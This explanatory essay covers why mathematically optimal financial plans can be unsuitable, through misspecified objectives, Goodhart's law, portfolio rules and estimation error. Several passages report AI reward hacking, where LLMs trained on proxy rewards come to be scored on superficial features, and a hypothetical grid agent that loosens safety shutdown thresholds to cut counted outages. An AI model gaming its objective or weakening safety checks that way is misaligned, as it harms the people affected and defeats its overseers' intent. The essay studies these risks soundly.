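# Mathematically optimal but personally unsuitable: objective optimisation and individual welfare

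## Background: an optimal answer and a suitable one

A recommendation can be mathematically optimal and still be wrong for the person who receives it. This happens when a planner or computer program correctly identifies the option that scores best on a stated measure, but the measure leaves out something that matters to that person. Economists, financial regulators and AI researchers have all studied the problem, mostly under different names. Personal finance offers the clearest examples because a financial plan usually aims to increase an explicit number, and rules in Britain and elsewhere require advice to suit the client.

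In *What economists get wrong about personal finance*, the economist Tim Harford (2023) recalls that a few months after finishing a master's degree in economics, he had a decently paid job and was living within his means. He had put all his savings into an account that required 90 days' notice for withdrawals because it paid the most interest. When his first tax bill arrived, he could not withdraw the money before the deadline, so his father covered the shortfall. His father had never studied economics, but thirty more years of life had taught him that surprises happen and that it is best to keep some cash within reach.

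Harford's decision has the same parts as any optimisation problem. The objective is the quantity to make as large as possible, here the interest earned in a year. The constraints are the limits that every option must respect, and the obvious one here is that he could not deposit more than he had. The optimum is the option that scores best on the objective among those the constraints allow. Write S for the savings, x for the part that goes into the notice account, and r₁ and r₂ for the interest rates with and without notice. The year's interest is then

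r₁x + r₂(S − x), where x lies between 0 and S.

As long as r₁ is higher than r₂, every extra pound in the notice account raises the total, so the optimum is to lock up all the savings (x = S). Suppose the savings are £5,000, the rates are 4% and 3%, and the tax bill is £1,500. Locking up everything earns £200 in a year, while keeping £1,500 within reach earns £185. The optimum earns £15 more but leaves the saver unable to pay the bill. If missing the deadline would cost £150 in penalties, borrowing and worry, the reserve is worth holding whenever the chance of such a bill is above one in ten.

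Interest was a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what a person cares about. Harford presumably cared about something like financial security. Any difference between the stated objective and what it was meant to capture is a misspecification. Economists use "utility" for a number that ranks outcomes by how much a person prefers them. Harford would surely have preferred a paid tax bill to an extra £15, so the option with the most interest did not have the most utility. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. It can also differ from utility, since people sometimes prefer things that do them no good. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of.

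Financial advisers also need to distinguish a client's risk tolerance from their capacity for loss. Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to accept possible losses, and advisers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Capacity for loss is how much the person can lose and still meet essential needs. Someone who enjoys a gamble but needs the money for next month's rent has a high tolerance and almost no capacity, while a rich pensioner who hates to see a share price fall has the reverse. *Assessing suitability* (2011), guidance from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, found that most advisers considered the client's attitude to risk but that many took too little account of capacity for loss. A page of the same title from its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, lists the two separately among the things an adviser must find out.

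Harford's account would have passed on both counts, since an ordinary savings account puts none of the capital at market risk, but he lacked access to the money. The Financial Services Authority described the same failure at some firms, which concentrated on the risk a customer would accept and then chose an investment that did not meet the customer's "need for access". Of 366 client files that it judged unsuitable between March 2008 and September 2010, 199 failed because the investment did not match the client's risk profile, and the other 167 failed for some other reason. The regulator chose firms partly because they were higher-risk, so these figures do not describe the whole market, but they suggest that advice can often be unsuitable even when it gets the risk right.

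### Three other ways for advice to go wrong

Bad financial advice often has a simpler cause, such as a wrong calculation, which anyone can find by redoing the sum. An article from MIT's Sloan business school on a talk by the finance professor Andrew Lo lists arithmetical precision and exact tax optimisation among the weak points of AI.

Another cause is a factual error. In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? published a test of AI tools built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, the amount that a saver in Britain may put into tax-free accounts each year. The allowance is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out the mistake. Here, too, the remedy is simply to look up the figure.

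An adviser may also serve its own interest. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) uses the trading platforms Robinhood and eToro to illustrate how design choices can reproduce or worsen the weaknesses of older financial intermediaries. It sets out five principles for AI financial planning and lists fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in the client's interest, separately from personalisation. The separation seems right, because even a loyal adviser can misjudge what the client needs. Disloyalty was not an issue in Harford's case, because he was advising himself.

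In this kind of failure, the calculation is right and the adviser is loyal, but the objective is not the person's. The plan assigned no value to Harford's ability to pay for something unexpected. Ignorance of the coming tax bill contributed to his trouble, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because his father's rule would have protected him without anyone knowing about the bill.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if engineers program a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales and horror stories, such as W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's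 death in a factory. Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a good measure of something tends to become unreliable once people use it to guide their decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated it in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to the law. In the original wording, quoted by Central Banking, any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The Bank had found a stable relation between the public's demand for money, incomes and interest rates, and used it to argue for lifting direct limits on lending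 in 1971. The relation broke down within a couple of years, which Goodhart attributes largely to banks competing harder for deposits. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that such relations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and that the breakdown was almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. He calls the law a "jocular footnote". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

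*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the slogan. Choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors (regressional). Pushing a measure to an extreme can lead to conditions where its old relation to the goal no longer holds (extremal). Intervening to raise the measure can break its connection with the goal (causal), and other people can exploit the measure for their own aims (adversarial). Harford's savings look most like the extremal kind. He benefited from moving the first few hundred pounds to a better-paying account, but he needed the last few hundred to pay a bill.

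The regressional effect is the mildest of the four, but it affects every inexact measure. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an option that scores ten points above average on M will on average be only five points above average on G, with the other five due to noise. Five points above average is still good, so on its own this effect makes an optimum disappointing but not harmful.

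*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines when harder optimisation makes results worse. Optimising harder keeps helping when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to check whether the highest scores reflect the goal or errors in the measure, but not a general reason to distrust optimisation.

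AI developers face the same problem when they train their systems. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they cannot directly optimise what they want from a model, so they train it on a proxy reward built from human ratings, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks. Early in training, high rewards correlate with good answers. Later, superficial features that merely accompany good answers can dominate the score. An LLM that gives financial advice could therefore be trained on one misspecified objective and then adopt another for a client's plan.

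### Where the gap can open

Turning a person's life into a computed recommendation takes several steps, and the objective can diverge from the person's welfare at any of them. The inputs may be guesses, such as the future return on shares, and changing them changes the optimum. The objective may omit a concern, as Harford's omitted ready cash. What someone wants is also hard to measure, partly because, as the finance professor Derek Tharp points out, people often have no clear or consistent understanding of their own values. Advice may also be sound for people in general but fit a particular person poorly. Researchers whose work MIT Sloan reports found that LLMs' money advice was surprisingly good overall, but relied too much on rules of thumb and adjusted too slowly when circumstances changed. Some people cannot follow the best plan, which helps to explain why, as Harford notes, many popular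 finance books tell readers to pay off their smallest debts first, although the standard economic advice is to clear the most expensive ones first. Finally, a plan may give people exactly what they want and leave them no better off, if there is more to welfare than getting what one wants.

### Whether optimisation is to blame

An economist could fairly reply that Harford optimised the wrong thing. If the formula also requires at least R pounds to stay within reach, the optimum becomes x = S − R, so he keeps his reserve and earns the most interest he can on the rest. On this view, an unsuitable answer was never the optimum of the right objective, and the remedy is to write a better objective. The planning researcher Michael Kothakota takes a similar approach. The Rational Reminder podcast episode *The Shape of Financial Planning* presents his use of optimisation with several objectives at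 once, under which two clients with identical finances can have very different best decisions.

*When Goodharting is optimal*, an essay on AI objectives, illustrates the general case with a toy robot that does not know which of two goals is right. One goal rewards each turn spent on a square to the left, the other each turn on a square to the right. If the left-hand goal is even slightly more probable, the best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Someone who held the right-hand goal would have agreed to this policy before knowing which goal would come out as more probable, because moving between the squares wastes turns. The essay argues that the policy seems wrong because the example leaves out the diminishing returns of human wants. Doubling the friendship in the world would not make up for losing all the fun. Once the goals include even mild diminishing returns, the robot divides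 its time between the squares. Ready cash also has diminishing returns, so the first £1,500 within reach is worth a great deal and the tenth £1,500 very little.

According to the essay, this defence requires that the right objective be among the candidates and not be rejected merely for being complicated. The candidates must also be on comparable scales and account for any diminishing returns. Ensuring that the right objective is properly considered seems to be the hardest part, and is where the defence is most vulnerable. The defence works best when somebody has already thought of the missing concern.

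In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) worry that an objective has too many flaws to list in advance, even though a designer can typically patch any one of them after finding it. They imagine a software agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded partly for keeping outages few. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer can forbid this, but nobody can list in advance all the other ways the agent might exploit the objective. Under stated conditions, they prove a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks, since most outcomes will turn out to be unreachable. For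 a software agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome would take terabytes and that perhaps millions or billions of outcomes would be needed.

That proof concerns an extremely capable agent with a vast range of options. Its main version also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is plainly untrue of household money, since someone who would hate to miss a £1,500 bill would also hate to miss a £1,600 one. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the information required would probably still be infeasible to obtain. The result has little bearing on a choice between two savings accounts.

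So the economist's reply is probably right about Harford's savings, but it gets weaker as the options multiply and the person's concerns become harder to list. Even in the easy case, somebody has to find out what belongs in the objective before the bill arrives. The father's rule doesn't require a list of concerns. Following it keeps money aside for surprises nobody has named, and costs £15 a year on the invented figures above.

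## How a financial plan is optimised, and how far the answer depends on its inputs

Harford knew the interest rate on each of his accounts, but someone deciding how much to invest in stocks has to estimate what they will earn and how widely those earnings could vary, and then decide how much the variation matters. Financial planners have formulas that turn these estimates into a percentage to hold in stocks. Small changes in the estimates can change the percentage a lot.

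### Weighing return against risk

The economist Harry Markowitz set out the standard method, mean-variance choice, in the 1950s. It reduces every possible portfolio to two numbers. The mean is the return an investor expects on average, and the variance measures how widely returns spread around it. (Volatility, the more familiar figure, is the square root of the variance.) The investor then picks the portfolio with the highest score, where

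score = mean − ½ × γ × variance

and γ is risk aversion, a measure of how strongly the investor dislikes uncertain outcomes.

The method gives a precise reason for diversifying. Samuelson (1967) showed that when investments have identical prospects and move independently, dividing a sum equally among them minimises the variance without changing the expected gain. With two such investments, each with a volatility of 18%, the combined volatility is 12.7%. Samuelson was still dissatisfied with using only the mean and the variance. One weakness is that a surprisingly good year raises the variance as much as an equally surprising bad one.

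### From estimates to a share in stocks

In 1969 Samuelson and the economist Robert Merton each applied similar reasoning to a whole lifetime. Their papers are the starting point for today's life-cycle models, which compute the best way to save, spend and invest from youth to death. In the simplest version, the investor has only a stock fund and a safe account.

Suppose stocks should return 4 percentage points a year more than the safe account, with a volatility of 18%. Someone who puts a fraction w of their savings into stocks expects to earn an extra 0.04w, and the variance of their return is 0.18² × w², or 0.0324w². Their score, measured from the safe rate, is

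0.04w − ½ × γ × 0.0324w².

The return grows in step with w, but the penalty for risk grows with its square. Each extra pound in stocks therefore adds the same return as the pound before it and a little more risk. It pays to keep adding pounds until the extra penalty equals the extra return, which happens when γ × 0.0324 × w = 0.04. Solving for w gives the rule:

share in stocks = (expected return above the safe rate) / (γ × variance).

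With these figures the share is 123% at γ = 1, 62% at γ = 2 and 31% at γ = 4. A client with £40,000 in savings would hold about £24,700 in stocks at γ = 2 and £12,300 at γ = 4. At γ = 1 the client would borrow £9,400 to hold £49,400 in stocks.

Coin tosses can illustrate these values of γ. Under the utility function normally used with the rule, a client with £40,000 and a γ of 1 would be barely willing to accept a toss that left them with either £80,000 or £20,000. At γ = 2, they would barely accept one that left them with £60,000 or £30,000. At γ = 4, they would risk falling to £32,000 only if winning brought them to at least about £111,000. Few people could confidently place themselves on this scale, and advisers usually have to infer γ from a questionnaire.

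The table below shows how the plan's value to the client changes when the adviser gets γ wrong. Each figure is the guaranteed annual sum, on top of safe interest, that the client would value as much as the plan.

| Client's true γ | 123% in stocks | 62% in stocks | 31% in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £988 | £741 | £432 |
| 2 | £0 | £494 | £370 |
| 4 | −£1,975 | £0 | £247 |

Holding half the best share of risky assets loses a quarter of the benefit of investing in them, while holding double loses all of it. A client with a risk aversion (γ) of 4 who receives the plan for γ = 1 would be better off paying nearly £2,000 a year to leave the plan than staying in it. An adviser who is unsure of a client's γ therefore has good reason to assume a high one.

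The expected return is just as hard to estimate. If stocks have a volatility of 18%, the average of a hundred years of returns still has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the estimate is 4%, the true figure could easily be 2.2% or 5.8%. At γ = 2, the optimal holding in stocks is £13,600 (34%) of the client's £40,000 in the first case and £35,800 (90%) in the second.

The answer also depends on what counts as the client's wealth. *Beyond the Status Quo* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2024) notes that Merton and Samuelson's result, a constant stock share throughout life, assumes that investment prospects never change and that people can trade their future earnings like any other asset. Nobody can sell their future wages, but wages still affect how much risk a person can take with savings. A young client with £40,000 in savings and secure future earnings worth £400,000 today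 has total wealth of £440,000, and 31% of that is about £136,000. Without borrowing, the closest they can get is to put all £40,000 into stocks. An adviser who ignored the wages would recommend £12,300, using the same γ and the same forecast. This is one of the usual reasons for advising young people to hold more stocks than old people.

### Maximising growth

When γ = 1, the score is roughly the rate at which savings grow in the long run. Volatility slows this growth. For example, someone who gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has only three-quarters of their money left, although their average return was zero. The loss of growth is close to half the variance, which is the penalty in the formula when γ = 1.

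The strategy of maximising long-run growth is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who proposed it in 1956. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, describe it as staking a fixed fraction of current wealth each time, and call the result "rather aggressive". For the client with £40,000, it means borrowing £9,400 to buy more stocks. Savings should then grow about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than in the safe account. Staking half the Kelly amount, a form of fractional Kelly, gives up only a quarter of that extra growth and cuts volatility from 22% to 11%. Staking twice the Kelly amount would eliminate the extra growth.

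Steep losses are normal. If the assumptions hold and the client follows the Kelly rule indefinitely, there is an even chance that the savings will at some point fall to half of what they would have been worth if all the money had gone into the safe account at the start. With half the Kelly stake, the chance is one in eight.

Samuelson objected, most famously in 1979, that growing rich as fast as possible is not everyone's goal. He accepted that a Kelly investor will almost certainly end up ahead of someone following a different strategy if both invest for long enough. But a small chance of ending up far behind may matter more to a cautious person than a large chance of finishing somewhat ahead, and a longer horizon does not change that. Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money* restricts the advice to people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth (γ = 1). In the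 table above, the Kelly plan is worth nothing to a client with a γ of 2.

Kelly's defenders have replied that the expected utility in Samuelson's counterexamples comes mainly from outcomes that almost never happen. According to *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, the probability of these outcomes shrinks towards zero over time, so people who pursue another utility function would almost surely end up with less utility, by their own standard, than if they had maximised growth. The paper concedes that the time available in economic problems is often not very long.

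With a 4% extra return and 18% volatility, a Kelly investor still has about a 27% chance of being behind the safe account after 30 years. It would take about 220 years for that chance to fall to 5%, and nearly 900 years to be 95% sure of beating the half-Kelly strategy. The defenders are right about the very long run, but Samuelson's objection is the one that applies to a person saving for retirement.

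*The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012) criticises expected-utility plans because they typically depend on the choice of a time horizon, which is rather arbitrary for a long-run investor. It proposes a compromise, which is to limit how far wealth may fall below its previous peak and maximise growth within that limit. A client may well find it easier to name a loss they could not bear than a value of γ, but the limit is one more input that somebody has to choose.

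### All stocks for life

Anarkulova and colleagues use a much more detailed life-cycle model, and investment experts disagree about their results. The model follows an American couple who start work at 25, save 10% of their pay and retire at 65. They withdraw 4% of their savings in the first year of retirement and the same amount, adjusted for inflation, every year after that. They also receive Social Security, the US state pension. The model maximises the expected utility of their spending in retirement and of whatever they leave behind, with γ set at 3.84.

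The data are monthly returns, after inflation, from 39 developed countries between 1890 and 2023, and cover more than 2,600 years when the countries are added together. To simulate a lifetime, the researchers picked a country and month at random, copied the returns that followed for an average of ten years, and repeated this until both members of the couple had died. Copying long stretches preserves patterns such as the tendency of stocks to recover after a crash. The researchers simulated a million lifetimes for each strategy and searched all the mixes of domestic stocks, international stocks, government bonds and bills (short-term government debt) in steps of one percentage point.

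The optimum was 33% domestic stocks and 67% international stocks, held for life, with no bonds or bills. This contradicts standard advice, especially the design of target-date funds, which are the usual default in American workplace pensions and move savers from stocks into bonds as they age. The table compares the optimum with four alternatives. The savings rate is the share of pay a couple would have to save to be as well off as if they saved 10% in the optimal portfolio. The losses are the largest falls from a peak, after inflation, in an average lifetime.

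| Strategy | Savings rate needed | Chance of running out of money | Largest loss while working | Largest loss in retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% domestic, 67% international stocks | 10.0% | 7.0% | 55% | 48% |
| Target-date fund | 16.1% | 19.7% | 52% | 40% |
| 60% domestic stocks, 40% bonds | 19.3% | 16.9% | 54% | 50% |
| Domestic stocks only | 16.3% | 17.1% | 67% | 62% |
| Bills only | 56.2% | 38.9% | 42% | 46% |

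The all-stock couple retires with $1.07 million on average, against $0.77 million in the target-date fund. More surprisingly, stocks also do better when things go badly. In the worst 5% of cases, the couple retires with $0.13 million or less in stocks, against $0.09 million or less in the target-date fund. Much of the fund's risk comes from inflation, which permanently erodes the value of bonds, and from long lives, since the fund holds only 17% in stocks for much of retirement.

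Stocks are still risky. An average worst loss of 55% would turn £40,000 into £18,000, and in one lifetime in twenty the loss before retirement is 76% or more (81% for the target-date fund). Anarkulova and colleagues acknowledge that many people will be inclined to sell after such a fall, and those who do would not get the plan's results. Anarkulova's earlier research had argued that stocks are riskier in the long run than people think. She told Emory Business that "stocks are risky but hey, you have to hold them anyway", provided that they are internationally diversified.

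The optimum barely changes when γ varies from 0.5 to 10, whereas γ greatly changes the result of Merton and Samuelson's rule. This is partly because the couple cannot borrow, so even the boldest investors cannot put more than 100% in stocks. Cautious investors also hold 100% in stocks because the model contains no safe account. Bills protect against a stock market crash, but inflation can destroy most of their value over a lifetime. In Rational Reminder's *Episode 350*, a podcast interview from March 2025, Scott Cederburg says that cautious investors choose this portfolio to avoid the worst outcomes of the alternatives, while bold investors choose it for its high returns.

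The objective is also fairly flat near the optimum. Any all-stock portfolio with between 11% and 55% in domestic stocks requires a savings rate below 10.5%. A couple who put a fifth of their money into bonds once they retire would need to save 10.1%. If this helps them worry less, the small increase in saving seems worthwhile, but they would not see this option in a plan that reports only the optimum. Holding a fifth in bonds for their whole lives would require saving 12%.

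### How the answer moves from bonds to stocks

To show where their result comes from, Anarkulova and colleagues also solve the plain mean-variance problem four times with γ fixed at 4. They change only whether the investor can buy international stocks and whether the risk estimates come from one-month or 30-year returns.

| Risk measured over | International stocks available? | Domestic stocks | International stocks | Bonds | Bills |
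|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | No | 41% | – | 20% | 39% |
| One month | Yes | 26% | 50% | 24% | 0% |
| 30 years | No | 70% | – | 0% | 30% |
| 30 years | Yes | 26% | 73% | 1% across bonds and bills | |

A client with £40,000 would therefore hold £16,400 in stocks under one set of assumptions and £39,600 under another, with no change in their attitude to risk.

Bonds lose their appeal because they get riskier as the horizon lengthens. Over one year their volatility is 9.5%, compared with 23.3% for international stocks. But bad years for bonds tend to follow one another, since high inflation and rising interest rates often last. Over 30 years, the annualised variance of bonds is 2.3 times its one-year level, while for international stocks it falls to 0.75 times the one-year level. Bonds also move more closely with domestic stocks over long periods, so they spread risk less well. Their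 average return after inflation was 0.95% a year, compared with 7.03% for international stocks.

These results suggest that much of the standard advice depends on treating each month's return as independent of the last and on leaving out foreign markets. When Cederburg and colleagues make both assumptions in their life-cycle model and let the couple choose a new mix at every age, the couple moves 60% of its money into bonds and bills at 65. Cederburg answers the charge that the all-stock result is sensitive to its assumptions by saying that people can buy international stocks and that returns are not independent. He seems right on both points, but it is harder to say whether the next 75 years will resemble the data.

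### The critics

Most of the published criticism concerns a 2023 version of the study, which recommended half domestic and half international stocks. The best-known critic is Clifford Asness, a cofounder of the investment firm AQR. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that urging people to buy whatever has gone up most is "finger painting" rather than financial analysis.

In AQR's *Why Not 100% Equities* (2024), Asness argues that investors should find the portfolio with the best return for its risk, which will normally include bonds, and then decide separately how much risk to take. He says that someone who wants a higher return should borrow to buy more of that portfolio instead of moving everything into stocks. He made the same case in the 1990s in *Why Not Equities*.

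Anarkulova and colleagues tested this by letting their couple borrow. At 1.4 percentage points above the yield on bills, the lowest rate they could find at a broker, the couple borrows 55% of its wealth and buys more stocks in almost the same proportions. If the couple borrowed the same amount to hold Asness's example of 60% domestic stocks and 40% bonds, it would have to save 24.4% of its pay to do equally well. The optimal portfolio includes bonds only when borrowing costs 0.37 points above bills, a rate closer to what large institutions pay. At that rate the couple borrows as much as the model permits and holds 15% in bonds. So Asness's advice may suit an institution, but it looks unhelpful for an ordinary saver. If anything, the model understates the risk of borrowing, because, as Cederburg points out, lenders may withdraw credit in a crisis and force investors to sell at the worst moment.

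Asness also thinks that past returns overstate future ones because stock prices rose relative to companies' earnings over the period. In response, the researchers let the couple change its portfolio according to the ratio of prices to dividends in its own market. Even when stocks are in the most expensive fifth of cases, the couple holds only 9% in bonds. This only partly answers the objection, because a general rise in valuations over the whole period would have raised returns in both the cheap and the expensive groups. The data do include some 30-year periods when investors in the biggest stock markets of the time lost money after inflation, such as in Britain after 1890 and Japan after 1990.

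He has a stronger objection to the claim that Americans could gain trillions of dollars by switching to stocks. Investors already own every stock, so some can buy more only if others sell, and a rush to buy would raise prices and lower future returns. Anarkulova and colleagues now say that they do not consider such effects. This makes no difference to a single client with £40,000, but it would matter to a regulator choosing a default for everyone.

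The retirement finance blog post *100% Stocks for the Long Run?* (Early Retirement Now, 2024) objects to the data, arguing that Americans have little reason to plan around returns from wartime Germany or Japan. It also tests the 50/50 portfolio for American retirees who withdrew 4% a year. For those who retired at the end of 1972, the portfolio would have kept about 80% of its inflation-adjusted value after 30 years, compared with 30% to 40% for portfolios of US assets only. But for those who retired in March 2000, all-stock portfolios had shrunk to roughly an eighth of their starting value by the end of 2023, while a portfolio with 40% in bonds still held 55%.

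These cases show that a strategy with good average results can still do badly for someone who retires in the wrong year. But they cover a few overlapping periods from one country, and the author chose market peaks. Cederburg reports that excluding data from before the end of the Second World War changes the optimum to 31% domestic and 69% international stocks, and that excluding Germany changes it to 34% and 66%. Excluding the United States has a larger effect, with 45% in domestic stocks. For someone certain that America's future returns will match its past ones, the optimum is to hold only American stocks. For someone who gives this a 50% chance, it is to hold 60% in them. The choice of data therefore strongly affects the optimal mix of stocks, but the optimal share of bonds is zero in all these tests.

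The blog also objects to the optimisation itself. A couple that must keep one portfolio for life may choose all stocks because they do so well during its working years, even if something safer would be better in retirement. The proper method is to choose again at every age. The 2025 version of the study does this, and the critic is partly right. At 65 the couple moves 27% of its money into bills, to guard against a crash just as withdrawals begin, but by 68 it has more than 90% in stocks again. The benefit is tiny, as the couple can cut its savings rate only from 10% to 9.93%. If the couple instead spends 4% of its current wealth each year, so that spending falls when markets do, the shift into bills disappears. The best portfolio at 65 therefore depends on the spending rule, which most people would not think of as an investment assumption.

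### Why optimisers favour overestimated options

An optimiser that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that has been overestimated, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the resulting disappointment the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten investments are all worth 5, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an error whose standard deviation is 2. On average, the highest estimate will be about 8.1. With a hundred investments, it will be about 10.

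So far the curse has cost the investor nothing, because all ten investments were equally good. But if there is an eleventh worth 6, and the analyst knows its value exactly, at least one of the ten inferior investments will look better than it about 39 times in 40, and the optimiser will choose an inferior one. This bias favours uncertain options most. The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average, moving less reliable estimates further. In the example, this would bring the estimates for all ten investments back to 5, and the optimiser would choose the eleventh.

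Portfolio optimisers are especially prone to the problem because they exploit small differences between similar assets. *An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification models* (2018) traces the term "error maximization" to a 1989 paper by Richard Michaud. Consider two stock funds that both truly earn 4% above the safe rate, with 18% volatility and a correlation of 0.9, so they rise and fall nearly together. At γ = 4, mean-variance choice puts 16% of the client's money into each. If the analyst estimates 4.5% for one fund and 3.5% for the other, the optimum becomes 55% in the first and minus 22% in the second. To exploit a difference that does not exist, the client would have to buy £21,900 of one fund and sell short £8,900 of the other, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Errors of this size are ordinary, since even a century of returns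 leaves a standard error of about 0.8 points on the estimated gap between the two funds' average returns.

The Kelly rule has a similar bias. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite a finding by Han, Yu and Mathew that, under standard assumptions, putting estimates into the formula produces stakes that are too large on average. Correcting for this leads to a fractional Kelly strategy. So when the inputs are estimates, even a growth-maximiser with no fear of losses has reason to stake less than the amount the formula gives.

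The all-stock result is less likely than these examples to be a fluke. Its search covered nearly 177,000 mixes, but similar mixes share the same data and tend to be wrong together, which leaves less room for one to win by chance. Bonds also remain unattractive when the researchers remove large parts of the data. The million simulated lifetimes make the arithmetic precise, but they offer limited reassurance because they all rearrange the same 134 years of history, in which wars and financial crises hit many countries at once.

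### Dividing the money equally

An investor might do better without such unreliable estimates. In 2009 the finance researchers Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared optimised portfolios with the simplest alternative, dividing the money equally among the available assets. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) recounts that they tested the standard mean-variance model and 13 extensions, covering almost all the prominent methods for reducing the effect of estimation error. Equal weighting generally performed as well as the models or better on data not used to fit them. DeMiguel and colleagues also showed that an optimiser needs a minimum length of past data before it can be expected to outperform equal weighting.

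Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek replied in 2012 that the comparison had been unfair to optimisation, because the mean-variance model had a higher target return than the equally weighted portfolio and so took on more risk and more estimation error. When they gave both the same expected return, the optimised portfolio performed better on most of the same datasets. They also proposed two strategies that beat equal weighting after trading costs, one based on estimates of volatility alone and the other on estimates of the ratio of reward to risk. This suggests that DeMiguel and colleagues had found a weakness in one aggressive way of optimising, and that less aggressive methods can still be worth using.

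Equal weighting can also be optimal. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) gives the exact condition for return forecasts in terms of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each item's errors vary together with those of every other item. Equal weights minimise the variance when every row of the table adds up to the same total. Each item then contributes the same amount to the overall risk, so moving weight from one to another cannot reduce it. Samuelson's identical, independent investments are the simplest case. Many real datasets come close to this condition, which helps to explain why equal weights are so hard to beat. Moving towards equal weights helps most over short horizons, where estimates are noisiest, and optimised weights become more competitive over longer ones.

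Equal weighting requires no forecasts, but the result depends on which assets are listed. Dividing £40,000 equally among domestic stocks, international stocks, bonds and bills puts half of it into stocks. If a pension provider adds two more stock funds to the menu, the stock share rises to two-thirds. Whoever draws up the list therefore largely decides how much risk the client takes, and a client with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 receives the same portfolio as one with a γ of 4.

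## What happens when the objective leaves something out

For the client with £40,000 and a risk aversion (γ) of 2, the optimal stock share was 62%. Suppose the client must also pay a £35,000 house deposit within a year. The formula uses only the expected return, the variance and γ. The deposit changes none of them, so the optimum is still 62%, or about £24,700 in stocks.

If stocks then fall by 35%, the client has about £31,350 left, ignoring interest, and cannot pay. To protect the £35,000 against such a fall, the client can afford to lose only £5,000. The stock share w must therefore satisfy

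0.35 × w × 40,000 ≤ 5,000,

which caps it at about 36%, or £14,300 in stocks.

If returns follow a bell curve with the return and volatility assumed earlier, the chance of a fall of 35% or more in one year is about 1.5%. But a client with 62% in stocks misses the deposit after any fall of more than about 20%, and the chance of that is about 9%. By the formula's measure, the cap reduces the plan's value from £494 a year to £406, so it is worth having if missing the deposit would cost the client more than about £1,200.

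An adviser could reach the same 36% by raising γ to about 3.5, but only by coincidence. A client with £400,000 could pay the deposit after almost any crash, and the higher γ would needlessly keep most of that money out of stocks. For a client with £36,000, the cap would be 8%, but a γ of 3.5 would still put 36% in stocks. The clients in all three cases dislike uncertainty equally but differ in their capacity for loss, which the formula omits.

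The cap also depends on how large a fall the adviser guards against. Guarding against a 55% fall would lower it to 23%. To be safe whatever happens to stocks, the client would keep £35,000 in the safe account and invest only the other £5,000.

### A model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of such omissions. It describes the world by a list of L attributes that a person cares about, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The person's utility U(s) and the cost C(s) both rise with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. Each attribute i also has a minimum value bᵢ.

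The person cannot list all L attributes that matter, so they give a machine a proxy that includes only J of them. The machine then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute k ends at its floor (sₖ = bₖ) if the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, and the machine settles on a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

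Harford's savings fit this description. His objective included interest but not ready cash. Both depended on the same £5,000, so ready cash fell to zero, its minimum. The client with the house deposit does better only because the penalty for variance happens to keep some money out of stocks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure than well-being. The table tracks the system from an invented starting point and assumes that it takes resources equally from diversity and well-being.

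| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
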